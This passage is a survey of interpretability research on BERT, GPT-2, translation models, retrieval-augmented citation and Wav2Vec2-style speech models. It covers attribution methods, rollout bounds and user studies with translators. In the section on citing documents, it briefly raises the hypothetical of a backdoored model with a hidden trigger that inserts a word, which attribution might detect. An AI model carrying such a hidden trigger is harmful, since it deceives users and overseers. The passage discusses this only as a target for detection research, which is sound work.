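The probe comparison is the least convincing of the three tests. The probes improved steadily from layer to layer, so any score that rises with depth will do well on this test, and any that falls, as the gradient score did, will do badly.

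The word-removal test is closer to a test of faithfulness, because it measures the effect on BERT's answer. Value Zeroing did best, but its correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 are modest. In one example sentence, removing *pictures* eliminated almost all of BERT's confidence in the right verb. Value Zeroing ranked *pictures* highest, while the gradient methods tended to highlight *hat*, an attractor.

The earlier success of rollout, which combines raw attention across layers, did not carry over to BERT, a widely used model. Its correlations in the second row are −0.10 and −0.07, compared with 0.71 in the small Amsterdam model. Both experiments were about grammatical number, so the task alone doesn't explain the difference. It may arise because BERT has twice as many layers, learned from general text, and gives a lot of attention to separator tokens.

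Mohebbi and colleagues also responded to Kobayashi's finding that BERT mostly preserves each word's state. They argued that comparing the new blend with the residual connection underestimates the mixing, because the residual connection carries a state that was already mixed in earlier layers. The same group later applied Value Zeroing to speech models.

### Several cues for one pronoun

Natural text often contains more than one cue to the correct pronoun. In *Mary loves playing the piano. She practices every day, and her music teacher says she is very talented*, three earlier words indicate that the last pronoun should be *she*. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) asked which of these cues a model relies on. They collected Wikipedia biographies containing two to six such cues and tested BERT, which uses the text on both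 sides of the pronoun, and GPT-2, which uses only the text before it.

According to Value Zeroing, BERT drew mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. When Amirzadeh and colleagues dropped the surname and replaced the first name with *he* or *she*, the pattern stayed the same, so names alone did not explain BERT's preference for the first cue. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

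Value Zeroing measures changes in a hidden state, and the model may not use everything in that state to choose its answer. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore added an intervention. They wrote a second version of each text with every cue changed to the opposite gender, for example *Amy Willinsky is an American actress* for *Ron Masak is an American actor*. They ran the model on the original but replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the vector from the changed text. The score is the drop in the probability of the correct pronoun:

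*p*(pronoun) − *p*(pronoun with one value vector replaced)

If the probability of *his* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3. Again, the first cue mattered most for BERT and the later cues for GPT-2. But in texts with only two cues, GPT-2 depended more on the first. This makes sense because the cues were usually a first name and a surname, and a surname gives little information about gender.

The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that Value Zeroing found something the models use, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 does not use the early cues. This is because the hidden state at the last cue can already include information from the earlier ones, and the replacement vector came from a text in which all of them had changed. The study also covers only cases that the models got right, and GPT-2's accuracy was 66.7% before fine-tuning and 77.9% after.

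### What happens to rollout in deep networks

In 2026, mathematicians studied what happens when rollout multiplies many matrices. In the two-token example, the full rollout matrix is [[0.525, 0.475], [0.435, 0.565]]. Its rows are more alike than those of either *A*₁ or *A*₂. The Dobrushin coefficient *κ* measures how much the rows of a matrix differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows, so it is 0 when all the rows are the same. Here *κ* is 0.3 for each layer and 0.09 for their product.

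Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, proved that when *κ* is small, every row is close to the average row. Rollout then gives nearly the same explanation for every position in the input. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 medical measurements, using one token per measurement. *κ* fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0029 with nine and 0.0000015 with 20, although the predictions were about equally accurate at every depth.

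Even so, the shared row was almost uniform in untrained networks but favoured some measurements in trained ones. Its top six measurements overlapped with those of a gradient-based attribution method by 50% to 78% on average, depending on depth, but the two rankings were almost uncorrelated over all 72 measurements. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads through the layers, and explicitly state that it is not a causal explanation or a faithful attribution.

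They also gave an upper limit for each layer, *κ*(*A*) ≤ ½(1 + *κ*(*W*)). *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives the condition under which the two sides are equal. In at least one of the pairs of tokens with the most dissimilar attention weights, each token must give itself at least as much attention as the other gives it. The two-token example fails this condition because, in layer 1, the first token gives itself 0.2 but the second gives it 0.6. The limit is 0.7 for each layer and 0.49 for both together, far above the true value of 0.09.

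Random matrices met the condition 24% to 30% of the time. In the image model DINOv2, it held for 24,566 of 24,576 image-layer pairs once Rola excluded special tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In transformers trained on tables of data, it held only 11% to 44% of the time. Even in DINOv2, the limit for the whole network was 5 to 30 times too high, because the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients.

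The more important result is strong evidence against treating rollout as a description of what a deep transformer does. For the largest DINOv2 model that Rola tested, which has 24 layers, the coefficient was 0.0022. If attention alone determined the mixing, all parts of an image would end up with nearly the same vector. But the model's vectors differ enough to outline objects and estimate depth for individual pixels, so the parts of the model that rollout ignores or simplifies must keep them apart. This supports the earlier objections about residual connections and feed-forward networks.

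### Measuring without a gold standard

These methods differ in how close they come to testing causes. Rollout and flow only process attention weights the model has already computed. Value Zeroing intervenes inside a layer but measures the effect on a hidden state. Replacing value vectors, as in the pronoun study, measures the effect on the answer, so it supports stronger claims about what the model uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the same kind of replacement to find circuits. Value Zeroing is still useful because it needs no second version of the text and shows how information moves between words other than the answer.

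In newer work, attention weights remain weak evidence of what information a model uses. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word anyway, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't. Attention to *Do not* was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which indicates where information could travel but not whether the model uses it.

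Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests is definitive, because there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model. A linguist's cue word, a probe and the effect of removing a word can each mislead. Gradients are particularly doubtful, since different gradient methods often disagree. Bibal and colleagues report a comparison by Michael Neely and others that found only slight agreement among several popular explanation methods, including attention. Neely's group concluded that researchers should stop using agreement between methods as a criterion.

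A claim that one score is "more faithful" than another holds only for the models, tasks and tests behind it. The evidence for Value Zeroing is fairly good for grammatical agreement in small English models, where it did well on three tests and matched a causal method in a later study. The evidence is much weaker for tasks such as sentiment or question answering, where nobody knows in advance which words should matter. Researchers can test methods on networks trained on artificial tasks with a known solution, as De Cao and colleagues did with counting digits, but a method that works there may fail on a large language model.

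## The InDeep consortium and explanations people can use, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, the Dutch groups have shared a grant for testing whether interpretability methods are useful in practice. The project, InDeep, covers text, speech and music. Willem Zuidema leads it from the University of Amsterdam, and the other members are Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud and the VU. The grant comes from the Dutch Research Agenda, a national programme for consortia of universities and outside organisations. The University of Groningen's *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020) gives the amount, which InDeep rounds to two million. The partners also contribute in kind. The project was originally due to finish in mid-2026, but VU Amsterdam gives the end date as 31 August 2027.

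InDeep's partners include the telecoms company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte, the translation company GlobalTextware, the music service Chordify and the research organisation TNO. InDeep works with them on three kinds of task. Justification tasks use explanations to give people meaningful feedback, for example in a system that searches large collections of emails for fraud. Augmentation tasks add knowledge from outside deep learning to improve a model's performance, as in music recommendation. Interaction tasks let users influence how a system works, for instance by adapting speech recognition to a non-standard accent. None of the three is aimed at catastrophic risk. Much of the consortium's speech research is more basic and examines what speech models encode.

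### Why attribution methods disagree

Justifying a decision with highlighted words requires choosing an attribution method, and different methods often highlight different words. At the VU, Jonathan Kamp, Lisa Beinborn and Antske Fokkens investigated why. They started with the number *k* of top-scoring words to compare, which researchers often choose arbitrarily.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compares six methods on a small relative of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The methods are LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients (the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and each of these multiplied by the input vector). For each test example, at least three people had marked the words that justified the correct answer, about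 four words on average.

To compare two methods, they took the *k* highest-scoring words from each. A word that both methods chose counts as 1, a word that only one chose counts as 0.5, and the score is the average over all the chosen words. If each method chooses four words and they have two in common, the score is

(2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.67

Two methods that select no words in common still score 0.5, so a score of 0.6 means little agreement. The score also tends to rise with *k*, because two methods that each select nearly the whole sentence must select mostly the same words.

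Kamp and colleagues proposed letting the scores determine *k* for each sentence. Their rule selects a word only if its score is above the sentence's average and higher than the scores of both neighbouring words. The following example uses invented scores.

| An | old | dog | sleeps | on | the | porch | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The average is about 0.33. With *k* fixed at three, a researcher would highlight *dog*, *porch* and *old*. The dynamic rule selects only *dog* and *porch*, because *old* probably belongs to the same signal as *dog*.

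The rule mainly helped the two methods that had agreed least with the others, but the gains were small. Compared with a fixed *k* of four, agreement rose by 0.02 for gradient times input and by 0.01 for integrated gradients. The rule selected about seven words per sentence for these methods, so part of the gain could come from highlighting more words.

A year later, the same researchers checked for this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024). They shuffled each method's scores within every sentence and measured how well the original and shuffled scores agreed. The integrated gradients scores agreed more with their own shuffled version (0.60) than with the scores from the other five methods (0.58 to 0.59). Gradient times input also often failed to beat its shuffled version. The researchers called both methods unreliable.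 They also improved the rule by comparing each score with the average of the positive scores only. This reduced *k* to an average of three to five words, and every method then did better than its shuffled baseline.

The 2024 study also found a linguistic reason for the disagreement. In 1,951 two-word phrases such as *the ships*, the plain gradient highlighted the noun. In 899 of these, gradient times input highlighted *the*. For three of the gradient methods, punctuation took up about a tenth of the top four places. Nearly every example contained two full stops, one at the end of each sentence, so full stops could hardly indicate the answer. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find roughly the right part of a sentence without identifying the right word.

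If so, methods should agree more when researchers compare whole phrases. Average agreement with the dynamic rule was 0.69 for phrases and 0.61 for words, but shuffled scores put through the same rule averaged about 0.66 and 0.58. Agreement was therefore only about 0.03 above chance for both, and the advantage of phrases largely disappears. Random choices gave lower baselines of 0.57 for phrases and 0.54 for words, but they are a less fair comparison because they assumed only four highlighted words per sentence, fewer than the rule usually selected.

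Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Kamp and colleagues argue that a result is more likely to be right if independent methods agree on it, but they warn that some methods agree because they have similar designs. LIME and SHAP, which agreed most, both hide parts of the input. For someone who has to justify a decision, the safest conclusion is that whether a single word is highlighted may depend as much on the method as on the model.

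### Finding the context behind a translation

Groningen's part of InDeep was about machine translation. In *InDeep × NMT* (2022), Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza planned to develop interpretability tools and then run a field study with professional translators to measure whether the tools made correcting machine translations more efficient and enjoyable.

They first needed software, because most attribution tools were for classifiers, which give one answer per text. A translation system makes a new prediction for every word it writes, and each prediction can have its own explanation. Sarti and three colleagues built an open-source toolkit for such systems, which *Inseq* (2023) describes as the first explicitly aimed at tasks like translation and dialogue. The toolkit can produce at least 500,000 scores for a 500-word output based on a 1,000-word input, far more than anyone can read, and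 gradient methods need a separate backward pass through the network for every output word.

Most of these scores are of little interest. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced PECoRe in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. PECoRe first finds the output words that depend on context, then explains only those. Sarti (2026) illustrated it in a talk at Northeastern University with the sentences *I moved the table. It was very heavy.* French has no neutral word for *it*, so the translator needs the first sentence to know that *it* refers to *la table*, which is feminine, and to write *elle* instead of *il*.

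In the first step, the model translates the second sentence with the first one available as context. PECoRe then removes the context, makes the model go through the same translation again and compares its predictions at each word. One way to measure the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which covers every word the model could have chosen:

*D* = Σ *p*(word with context) × ln [*p*(word with context) / *p*(word without context)]

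Suppose the model gives *elle* a probability of 0.9 and *il* 0.1 with the context, but 0.2 and 0.8 without it. Then *D* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. *D* is 0 at a word where the context doesn't change the probabilities. PECoRe flags words that score well above the sentence's average. It should flag *elle* but not the feminine adjective *lourde* ("heavy"), because the model has already written *elle* by then and can choose the right ending without the context.

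In the second step, PECoRe looks for the cause of each flagged word by calculating how strongly a small change to each context word's vector would affect the difference between the two predictions. In the example, *table* should have the highest score. A person can then check the pair *table* and *elle*.

Sarti and colleagues tested each step on 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the words that depend on context and the clues to them. In the first step, the divergence did as well as or better than simpler comparisons of a word's probability with and without context. In the second step, gradients were the most robust. Some attention heads did well when the researchers supplied the correct context-dependent words, but their results fell most when PECoRe used the words it had detected itself.

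The tests also showed how often a model is right without using the context. After extra training, the largest French model got 83% of the ambiguous pronouns in one dataset right, but it needed the context for only 58%. For the other 25%, the correct answer matched what the model would have written without the context, often the masculine form.

PECoRe was most informative on ordinary, unannotated text. In one passage, a *mob of market women* forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence describes how *they* travelled. French uses the masculine *ils* for a mixed group, but the model wrote the feminine *elles*. PECoRe traced this to the market women, so the model had apparently connected the pronoun to the wrong people. In another text, a model turned the rugby score *26-00* into *26:00*, an error that a researcher would be unlikely to write a test for in advance.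 PECoRe pointed to the time *10:00* in the previous sentence.

These explanations are still hypotheses. In the Northeastern talk, Sarti described PECoRe's results as "just attributional", with no evidence of causation, and suggested using them to decide which interventions to try. The first step does test the effect of removing the context, so the evidence that *elle* depends on it is fairly strong. The evidence that *table* is responsible is weaker because it comes from gradients.

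### Citing the documents a model used

Many question-answering systems search for relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the question. Readers can check an answer more easily if it cites these documents. A developer can ask the model to add citations as it writes, or use a second model to judge which documents support each sentence. Either way, the citations may be plausible but unfaithful, since a document can support a sentence that the model produced from memory.

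*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapted PECoRe to this problem. Its method, MIRAGE, finds the words in an answer that depend on the documents, traces each one back to the words that influenced it, and cites the documents that contain those words.

They first compared MIRAGE with human judgements of whether a document supported an answer, using 1,144 examples in five languages. MIRAGE, which needed no translation, agreed with people 83.4% of the time without labelled examples and 86.7% after the researchers used some to adjust its threshold. A large specialised model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, scored 84.2% when given translations into English and 68.0% without them.

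The second test used long answers to everyday questions. The answers had no human labels, so Qi and colleagues used the specialised model's judgements as the reference.

| Model | Source of citations | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

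MIRAGE's citations were clearly better than Zephyr's own. For LLaMA 2, MIRAGE found more of the right citations than the model did, but also many more wrong ones. The models' own citations were a weak baseline, since neither model had special training in citing sources and both left more than half of their sentences without a citation.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the reference. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can *prevent* false alarms, and cited a document about entering a code to *stop* the siren after an accidental alarm. The specialised model accepted this citation, probably because the wording was similar. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues consider correct. If they are right, some of MIRAGE's better decisions lower its scores in the table.

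The comparison also mixes two questions. People and the specialised model judged whether a document *supports* a sentence, while MIRAGE estimates whether the answering model *used* the document. A reader checking a medical claim mainly needs to know about support, but use matters more to someone investigating the model. Sarti gave the example of a model with a hidden trigger that makes it insert a certain word. Sarti expects attribution to find the trigger, which comparing the answer's wording with the documents would miss, but the group has not tested this.

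MIRAGE needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed commercial systems. Qi and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and the method requires more computation for larger models and longer documents.

### Error highlights for professional translators

The field study that Sarti and Bisazza had planned became *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether highlighting possible errors helps professionals correct a machine translation. Two translation companies, one of them GlobalTextware, recruited 42 freelance translators working from English into Italian or Dutch.

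Of the 42 translators, 24 took part in the main comparison, six had corrected the texts beforehand, and 12 judged the quality of the results. The main group worked on 64 documents, a mix of social media posts and medical abstracts, under one of four conditions. Some saw no highlights. Some saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which served as a best case. Others saw highlights on errors predicted by XCOMET, a large model trained on human error annotations.

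The fourth condition used the translation model's uncertainty about each word. The researchers ran the model ten times while randomly switching off some of its units and measured how much each word's probability varied. Greater variation indicates greater uncertainty. This method requires no examples of errors.

Before the main task, the researchers sorted the translators by speed and put one fast, one average and one slow person in each condition for each language. They also added 13 serious errors to the translations, such as a reversed number or a *not* that changed the meaning, to see who would correct them.

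Highlights didn't make translators consistently faster. Speed varied much more between individual translators than between types of highlight. Two thirds of the translators with highlights were slower on medical texts than when they later worked without them, and some took twice as long, but the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, which is slow, while problems of style are quick to fix.

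The effect on how much people changed depended on the language.

| Highlights based on | Italian: text changed | Italian: highlighted text changed | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: highlighted text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | 14% | – |
| Other translators' edits | 12% | 37% | 10% | 26% |
| Model uncertainty | 13% | 25% | 11% | 20% |
| XCOMET | 16% | 28% | 9% | 24% |

Italian translators changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while Dutch translators changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may contribute, but each condition had three translators per language, so individual habits could also explain much of the difference.

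Because highlighting might encourage people to edit whatever is marked, the researchers compared the highlights with the edits of translators who had never seen them. These translators were 1.8 to 6 times as likely to change words inside the highlighted passages as words outside them. For random highlights the ratio was only about 1.2, so the highlights did mark real problems. Model uncertainty did about as well as XCOMET, a good result for a method that needs no training data.

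Overall quality scores differed little between the conditions. The clearest benefit was that translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the 13 planted errors. This is the best evidence from the Groningen research that information from inside a model can improve someone's work. The evidence is limited because each condition had only six translators, and because XCOMET's highlights and those based on human edits produced a similar benefit without using the translation model's internals.

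Most of the translators said the highlights improved neither their speed nor their quality and did not help them find errors they would have missed. Several called them "more of an eye distraction". Even among those who saw the best-case highlights, only one found that they made editing faster and easier. People can misjudge what helps them, so these opinions don't contradict the result for serious errors, but the 2022 plan had promised work that was more enjoyable as well as more efficient.

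### What "actionable" means

Sarti defended the resulting thesis, *From Insights to Impact*, in December 2025. It was InDeep's first completed doctorate, and in 2026 it won the thesis award of the European Association for Machine Translation (EAMT 2026). Sarti argues that interpretability research has produced many insights but few benefits for users, and that researchers should go on to test their methods with the people meant to use them.

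An earlier study in the thesis supports the case for such tests. Eighteen professionals translated into six languages, and machine translation saved them much more effort in some languages than in others. Standard automatic quality scores were poor predictors of how much time the translators saved. Benchmark results for an explanation method could be equally poor predictors of its value to a translator.

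The thesis also uses a model's internals to control its output. For literary translation, Sarti and colleagues identified internal features associated with the style of individual translators and adjusted them while the model was writing. The results were about as close to a translator's style as those from a prompt containing several examples. The method also avoided the computation needed to process a long prompt, which is useful even if nobody looks at an explanation.

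Other researchers share the concern raised in the thesis. InDeep reports that Ivan Titov gave a talk titled "Why Do Interpretability Research? From Frustration to Actionability" at the workshop before the defence. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks suitable evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. They propose judging work by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, and whether anyone has validated them.

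This demanding standard suits some work better than others. Knowing how an LSTM stores whether a subject is singular or plural may be valuable to linguists without changing any decision. But the standard seems fair when researchers promise to help users. PECoRe found specific translation errors that a developer could investigate, and MIRAGE gives readers sources to check. But the evidence for both comes from annotated datasets and selected examples, and does not include measurements of people doing their jobs.

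The thesis summary is more positive about the highlights than the original study. It concludes that they help translators catch mistakes they would otherwise miss, but require more mental effort. The results on the planted errors support this, although most of the translators disagreed. The highlights showed only where a translation might be wrong. Neither of the thesis's two user studies tested whether translators work better when they can see why the model chose a word, which is the kind of explanation PECoRe was designed to give.

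## What speech transformers encode, 2022 to 2026

The speech models that the Tilburg group built in 2017 needed a photograph for every recording. Most newer models are transformers that learn from recordings alone. InDeep researchers in Tilburg, Amsterdam, Nijmegen and Groningen have studied what these models encode about language and whether methods developed for text also work on sound.

### Learning without transcripts

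These groups have studied Wav2Vec2, which Facebook released in 2020, more than any other model. It receives a waveform of 16,000 numbers per second, which a convolutional network condenses into vectors called frames. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds of sound and a new one starts every 20 milliseconds, so one second gives about 50 frames. Twelve transformer layers, or 24 in larger versions, then mix information between the frames.

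Pre-training hides some of the frames from the transformer layers. For each gap, the model has to pick out the missing sound from a list that also contains distractors, using the sound on both sides. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the recording itself supplies the right answers. If *c* is the transformer's output at the gap and *q* is the vector for the missing sound, the main part of the training error is

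*L* = −ln [ exp(cos(*c*, *q*) / 0.1) / Σ exp(cos(*c*, *q*′) / 0.1) ]

where *q*′ runs over the missing sound and all the distractors. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 for the missing sound and 0.7 and 0.5 for two distractors. The missing sound then gets a probability of 0.87, and the error is 0.14. To build a speech recogniser, developers add an output layer and fine-tune the model on transcribed recordings.

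Speech transformers are pre-trained without reference to words or grammar, and it is harder to find out what they have learned than with text models. Recordings don't mark word boundaries as text does, and the same word sounds different from one speaker to the next. Researchers usually run a program that aligns the recording with a transcript to work out which frames, about 3,000 per minute of speech, belong to which word.

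### *Livre* or *livres*

Spoken French usually marks singular and plural only on determiners and pronouns. In *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), *livres* sounds exactly like the singular *livre*, so a speech recogniser needs the word *les* to spell the noun correctly. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used such homophones to trace how speech models use context. They collected 1,000 recordings in which five models had all correctly transcribed both the cue (*les*) and the target (*livres*). Words in these recordings averaged 369 milliseconds, or 19 frames.

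Two of the models were large versions of Wav2Vec2 fine-tuned on French, and they produce letters directly from the frames. The other three were different sizes of Whisper. Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, using both the encoded sound and the text written so far.

Value Zeroing measures how much one word's hidden state changes without another word's contribution. The researchers adapted it by removing the contributions of all the cue's frames at once. In one of the Wav2Vec2 models, the cue contributed most to the target at layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24, and a probe for singular and plural improved sharply around layer 10. In Whisper's encoder, the cue contributed little more than in an untrained network until the last few layers. In the decoder, the written *les* contributed strongly. Probes on the decoder were almost perfect, but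 they were also very accurate on an untrained decoder, because *livre* and *livres* are spelled differently.

The researchers then replaced the cue with silence in the recording. The Wav2Vec2 models became much less confident in the correct spelling. Whisper's confidence hardly changed, but it did fall when the researchers blanked out the written cue in the decoder. This is strong evidence that the two designs resolve agreement in different places. Whisper needs the sound of *les* to write the word, but in the silencing test the written *les* was still available to the decoder.

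### Grammar or only words

To choose between *livre* and *livres*, a model has to connect the noun to another word. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) used two probes to look for the structure of whole sentences. One predicted the depth of a sentence's syntax tree from the average of its frames. The other, a trainable version of Tilburg's representational similarity analysis, compared hidden states with the tree fragments that sentences share. The researchers removed the words from the trees so that shared vocabulary could not raise the score.

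Both probes scored highest on the middle to deep layers, though generally lower than on BERT. In models trained only to predict sound, the scores for tree depth fell in the last layers to about their level in the first layers. Fine-tuning on transcripts reduced this drop, and a model trained to match spoken captions with pictures showed no drop.

The researchers also tried a "bag of words", which records the words in a sentence but not their order. Its scores were close to those of the speech models, so the researchers concluded that most of the syntactic information was entangled with information about words. A probe can partly predict a sentence's structure from its vocabulary because certain words tend to occur in complex sentences.

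Three years later, the same group and Martijn Bentum in Nijmegen tested this by reversing the direction of the probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predicted the hidden states from known features: acoustic measurements, speech sounds, the speaker's identity, word vectors and syntax. They measured *U*, the share of the variance in the hidden states that the features left unexplained, and removed one group of features at a time:

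contribution of syntax = *U*(all features except syntax) − *U*(all features)

In an invented example, if *U* is 0.60 with all the features, 0.62 without syntax and 0.70 without word vectors, then syntax contributes 0.02 and word vectors contribute 0.10. Syntax's contribution includes only what the other features can't explain.

Removing the syntax features increased the unexplained variance in both BERT and Wav2Vec2, even when the word vectors were kept. Words contributed more than syntax in every model, and both contributed more in BERT. The speech models therefore seem to encode some information about sentence structure beyond the words. The evidence is not conclusive, because the syntax features included each word's position and the length of the sentence, which can be useful even if a model encodes no grammar.

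The reversed probe also shows that an ordinary probe's accuracy can be misleading. An ordinary probe on Wav2Vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet speech sounds explained more of the variance in the hidden states than the speaker did. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, a probe could still detect speech sounds in the top layers, although they explained almost none of the variance there. Information that explains little variance could still affect the model's output, but this method doesn't test for that because it includes no intervention.

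### Does it help to train on Dutch?

Most research on speech models uses English. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a Wav2Vec2 model on 831 hours of Dutch, including Flemish. They compared it with three other models, one trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, one on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, and one only on non-speech sounds.

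Probes identified 37 Dutch speech sounds most accurately in the Dutch model. The advantage was small, probably because Dutch shares many of these sounds with the other languages. However, the Dutch model separated typically Dutch vowels such as *uu*, *eu* and *ui* more clearly, and its advantage was larger for words.

The advantage for speech sounds was much less clear in a test that compared hidden states directly, without a trained probe, as Tilburg's 2017 test with three syllables did. Such a test can miss information that takes up only a small part of the hidden state, as information specific to Dutch may. A study that used only this test might have concluded that the training language hardly matters.

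The researchers also fine-tuned each model on 78 hours of read Dutch and measured the percentage of words it got wrong.

| Pre-training | Read speech | Audiobooks | Short read sentences | News and telephone calls | Face-to-face conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 65.6 |
| 23 languages | 12.7 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 78.8 |
| English | 21.5 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 53.1 | 84.4 |
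| Non-speech sounds | 43.5 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 94.9 |

The multilingual model had received 4,500 hours of Dutch, over five times as much as the Dutch model, so the amount of Dutch doesn't explain the Dutch model's advantage. The type of speech might explain some of it, because the Dutch model's training data included conversations and came from the same collections as the first three test sets. The Dutch model also did better on the last two, so this overlap isn't the whole explanation, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the language from that of the style of speech.

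In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) compared word stress in five languages using a single model pre-trained on 128 languages. Dutch, English and German have variable stress. The Dutch word *kanon*, for example, means a canon of works when stressed on the first syllable and a cannon when stressed on the second. Stress in Hungarian and Polish is largely fixed. The researchers trained classifiers to tell stressed from unstressed vowels in two-syllable words. Of the layers they tested, layer 17 gave the best results in all five languages, far better than measurements of duration, loudness and pitch. The classifiers worked less well on languages they were not trained on, and their results fell into two groups, one for variable stress and one for fixed stress.

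The results for Hungarian and Polish are hard to interpret, because every two-syllable word in those data was labelled as stressed on its first syllable. Bentum and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier could succeed by detecting the start of a word, without any information about stress. This could also have produced the two groups. A classifier that only detects the start of a word would mislabel the quarter of Dutch words in the data that had stress on the second syllable.

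### Highlights that change with the random seed

InDeep researchers presented both of these studies at the Interspeech conference in Rotterdam in August 2025. In the same session, they presented a test of whether feature attribution gives consistent results for speech. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Wav2Vec2 nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, the speaker, or the action, object and location in a spoken command. All of the models averaged at least 99% accuracy and nearly always gave the same answers.

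The researchers reasoned that such similar models should rely on similar parts of a recording. They took the highest-scoring 20% of the input for each model and calculated how much of it two models had in common:

agreement = (number of parts in both top 20%) / (number of parts in one top 20%)

If each model's top 20% contains 100 frames and 45 of them are the same, agreement is 0.45. Chance is about 0.20.

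The study tested two gradient methods, including integrated gradients, and two that hide parts of the input, including LIME. Agreement was mostly below 0.6, whether the methods scored the waveform, a spectrogram or the frames from the convolutional network. Integrated gradients was usually the most consistent, but its agreement stayed below 0.5 for most tasks, and LIME's was often barely above chance. Combining the scores over whole words did not help.

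This is probably because the parts are so small. A few seconds of speech contain tens of thousands of values, and neighbouring values carry much the same information. Changing any one of them barely affects the answer, so noise can decide which scores come out highest, and adding up the scores afterwards doesn't recover a clear signal.

Agreement was much higher when the researchers hid whole words and measured the effect directly, but only for spoken commands. A command to turn on the kitchen lights depends on a few specific words, so hiding one has a large effect. Clues to a speaker's gender or identity are spread throughout the recording.

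That explanation also raises a problem for the test. If a recording contains many clues to the speaker, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, and a faithful method should then give different scores. The level of agreement therefore doesn't prove whether the method is faithful to either model. Low agreement does mean that a highlighted moment in one model's input is poor evidence of what speech classifiers use in general.

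### Comparisons with human listeners

English words can begin with *tr* and *sl* but not with *tl* or *sr*. Linguists call such restrictions phonotactic. In a classic experiment by Massaro and Cohen, people who heard a sound between *l* and *r* tended to perceive it as *r* after *t* and as *l* after *s*. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) repeated the experiment with Wav2Vec2, using synthetic syllables that changed from *l* to *r* in 11 steps.

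They compared the hidden state for each ambiguous sound *X* with those for a clear *l* and a clear *r*:

sim(*X*, *r*) = 1 − *D*(*X*, *r*) / [*D*(*X*, *r*) + *D*(*X*, *l*)]

*D* is one minus the cosine similarity. A sound at distance 0.1 from *r* and 0.3 from *l* scores 0.75, so it is closer to *r*. In a model fine-tuned for English speech recognition, the preference changed from *l* to *r* at step 4 after *t* and at step 6 after *s*. People show a bias in the same direction. The effect was absent in the first transformer layer and emerged around the fourth. A model without fine-tuning showed a weaker effect, so the bias doesn't depend on training to output letters. An untrained network and one trained on non-speech sounds did not show it.

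These controls make it likely that the bias comes from exposure to speech. To show that it comes from the rules of English, researchers would also need a model trained on a language that allows *tl*. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call the experiments exploratory and want tests with more sound combinations.

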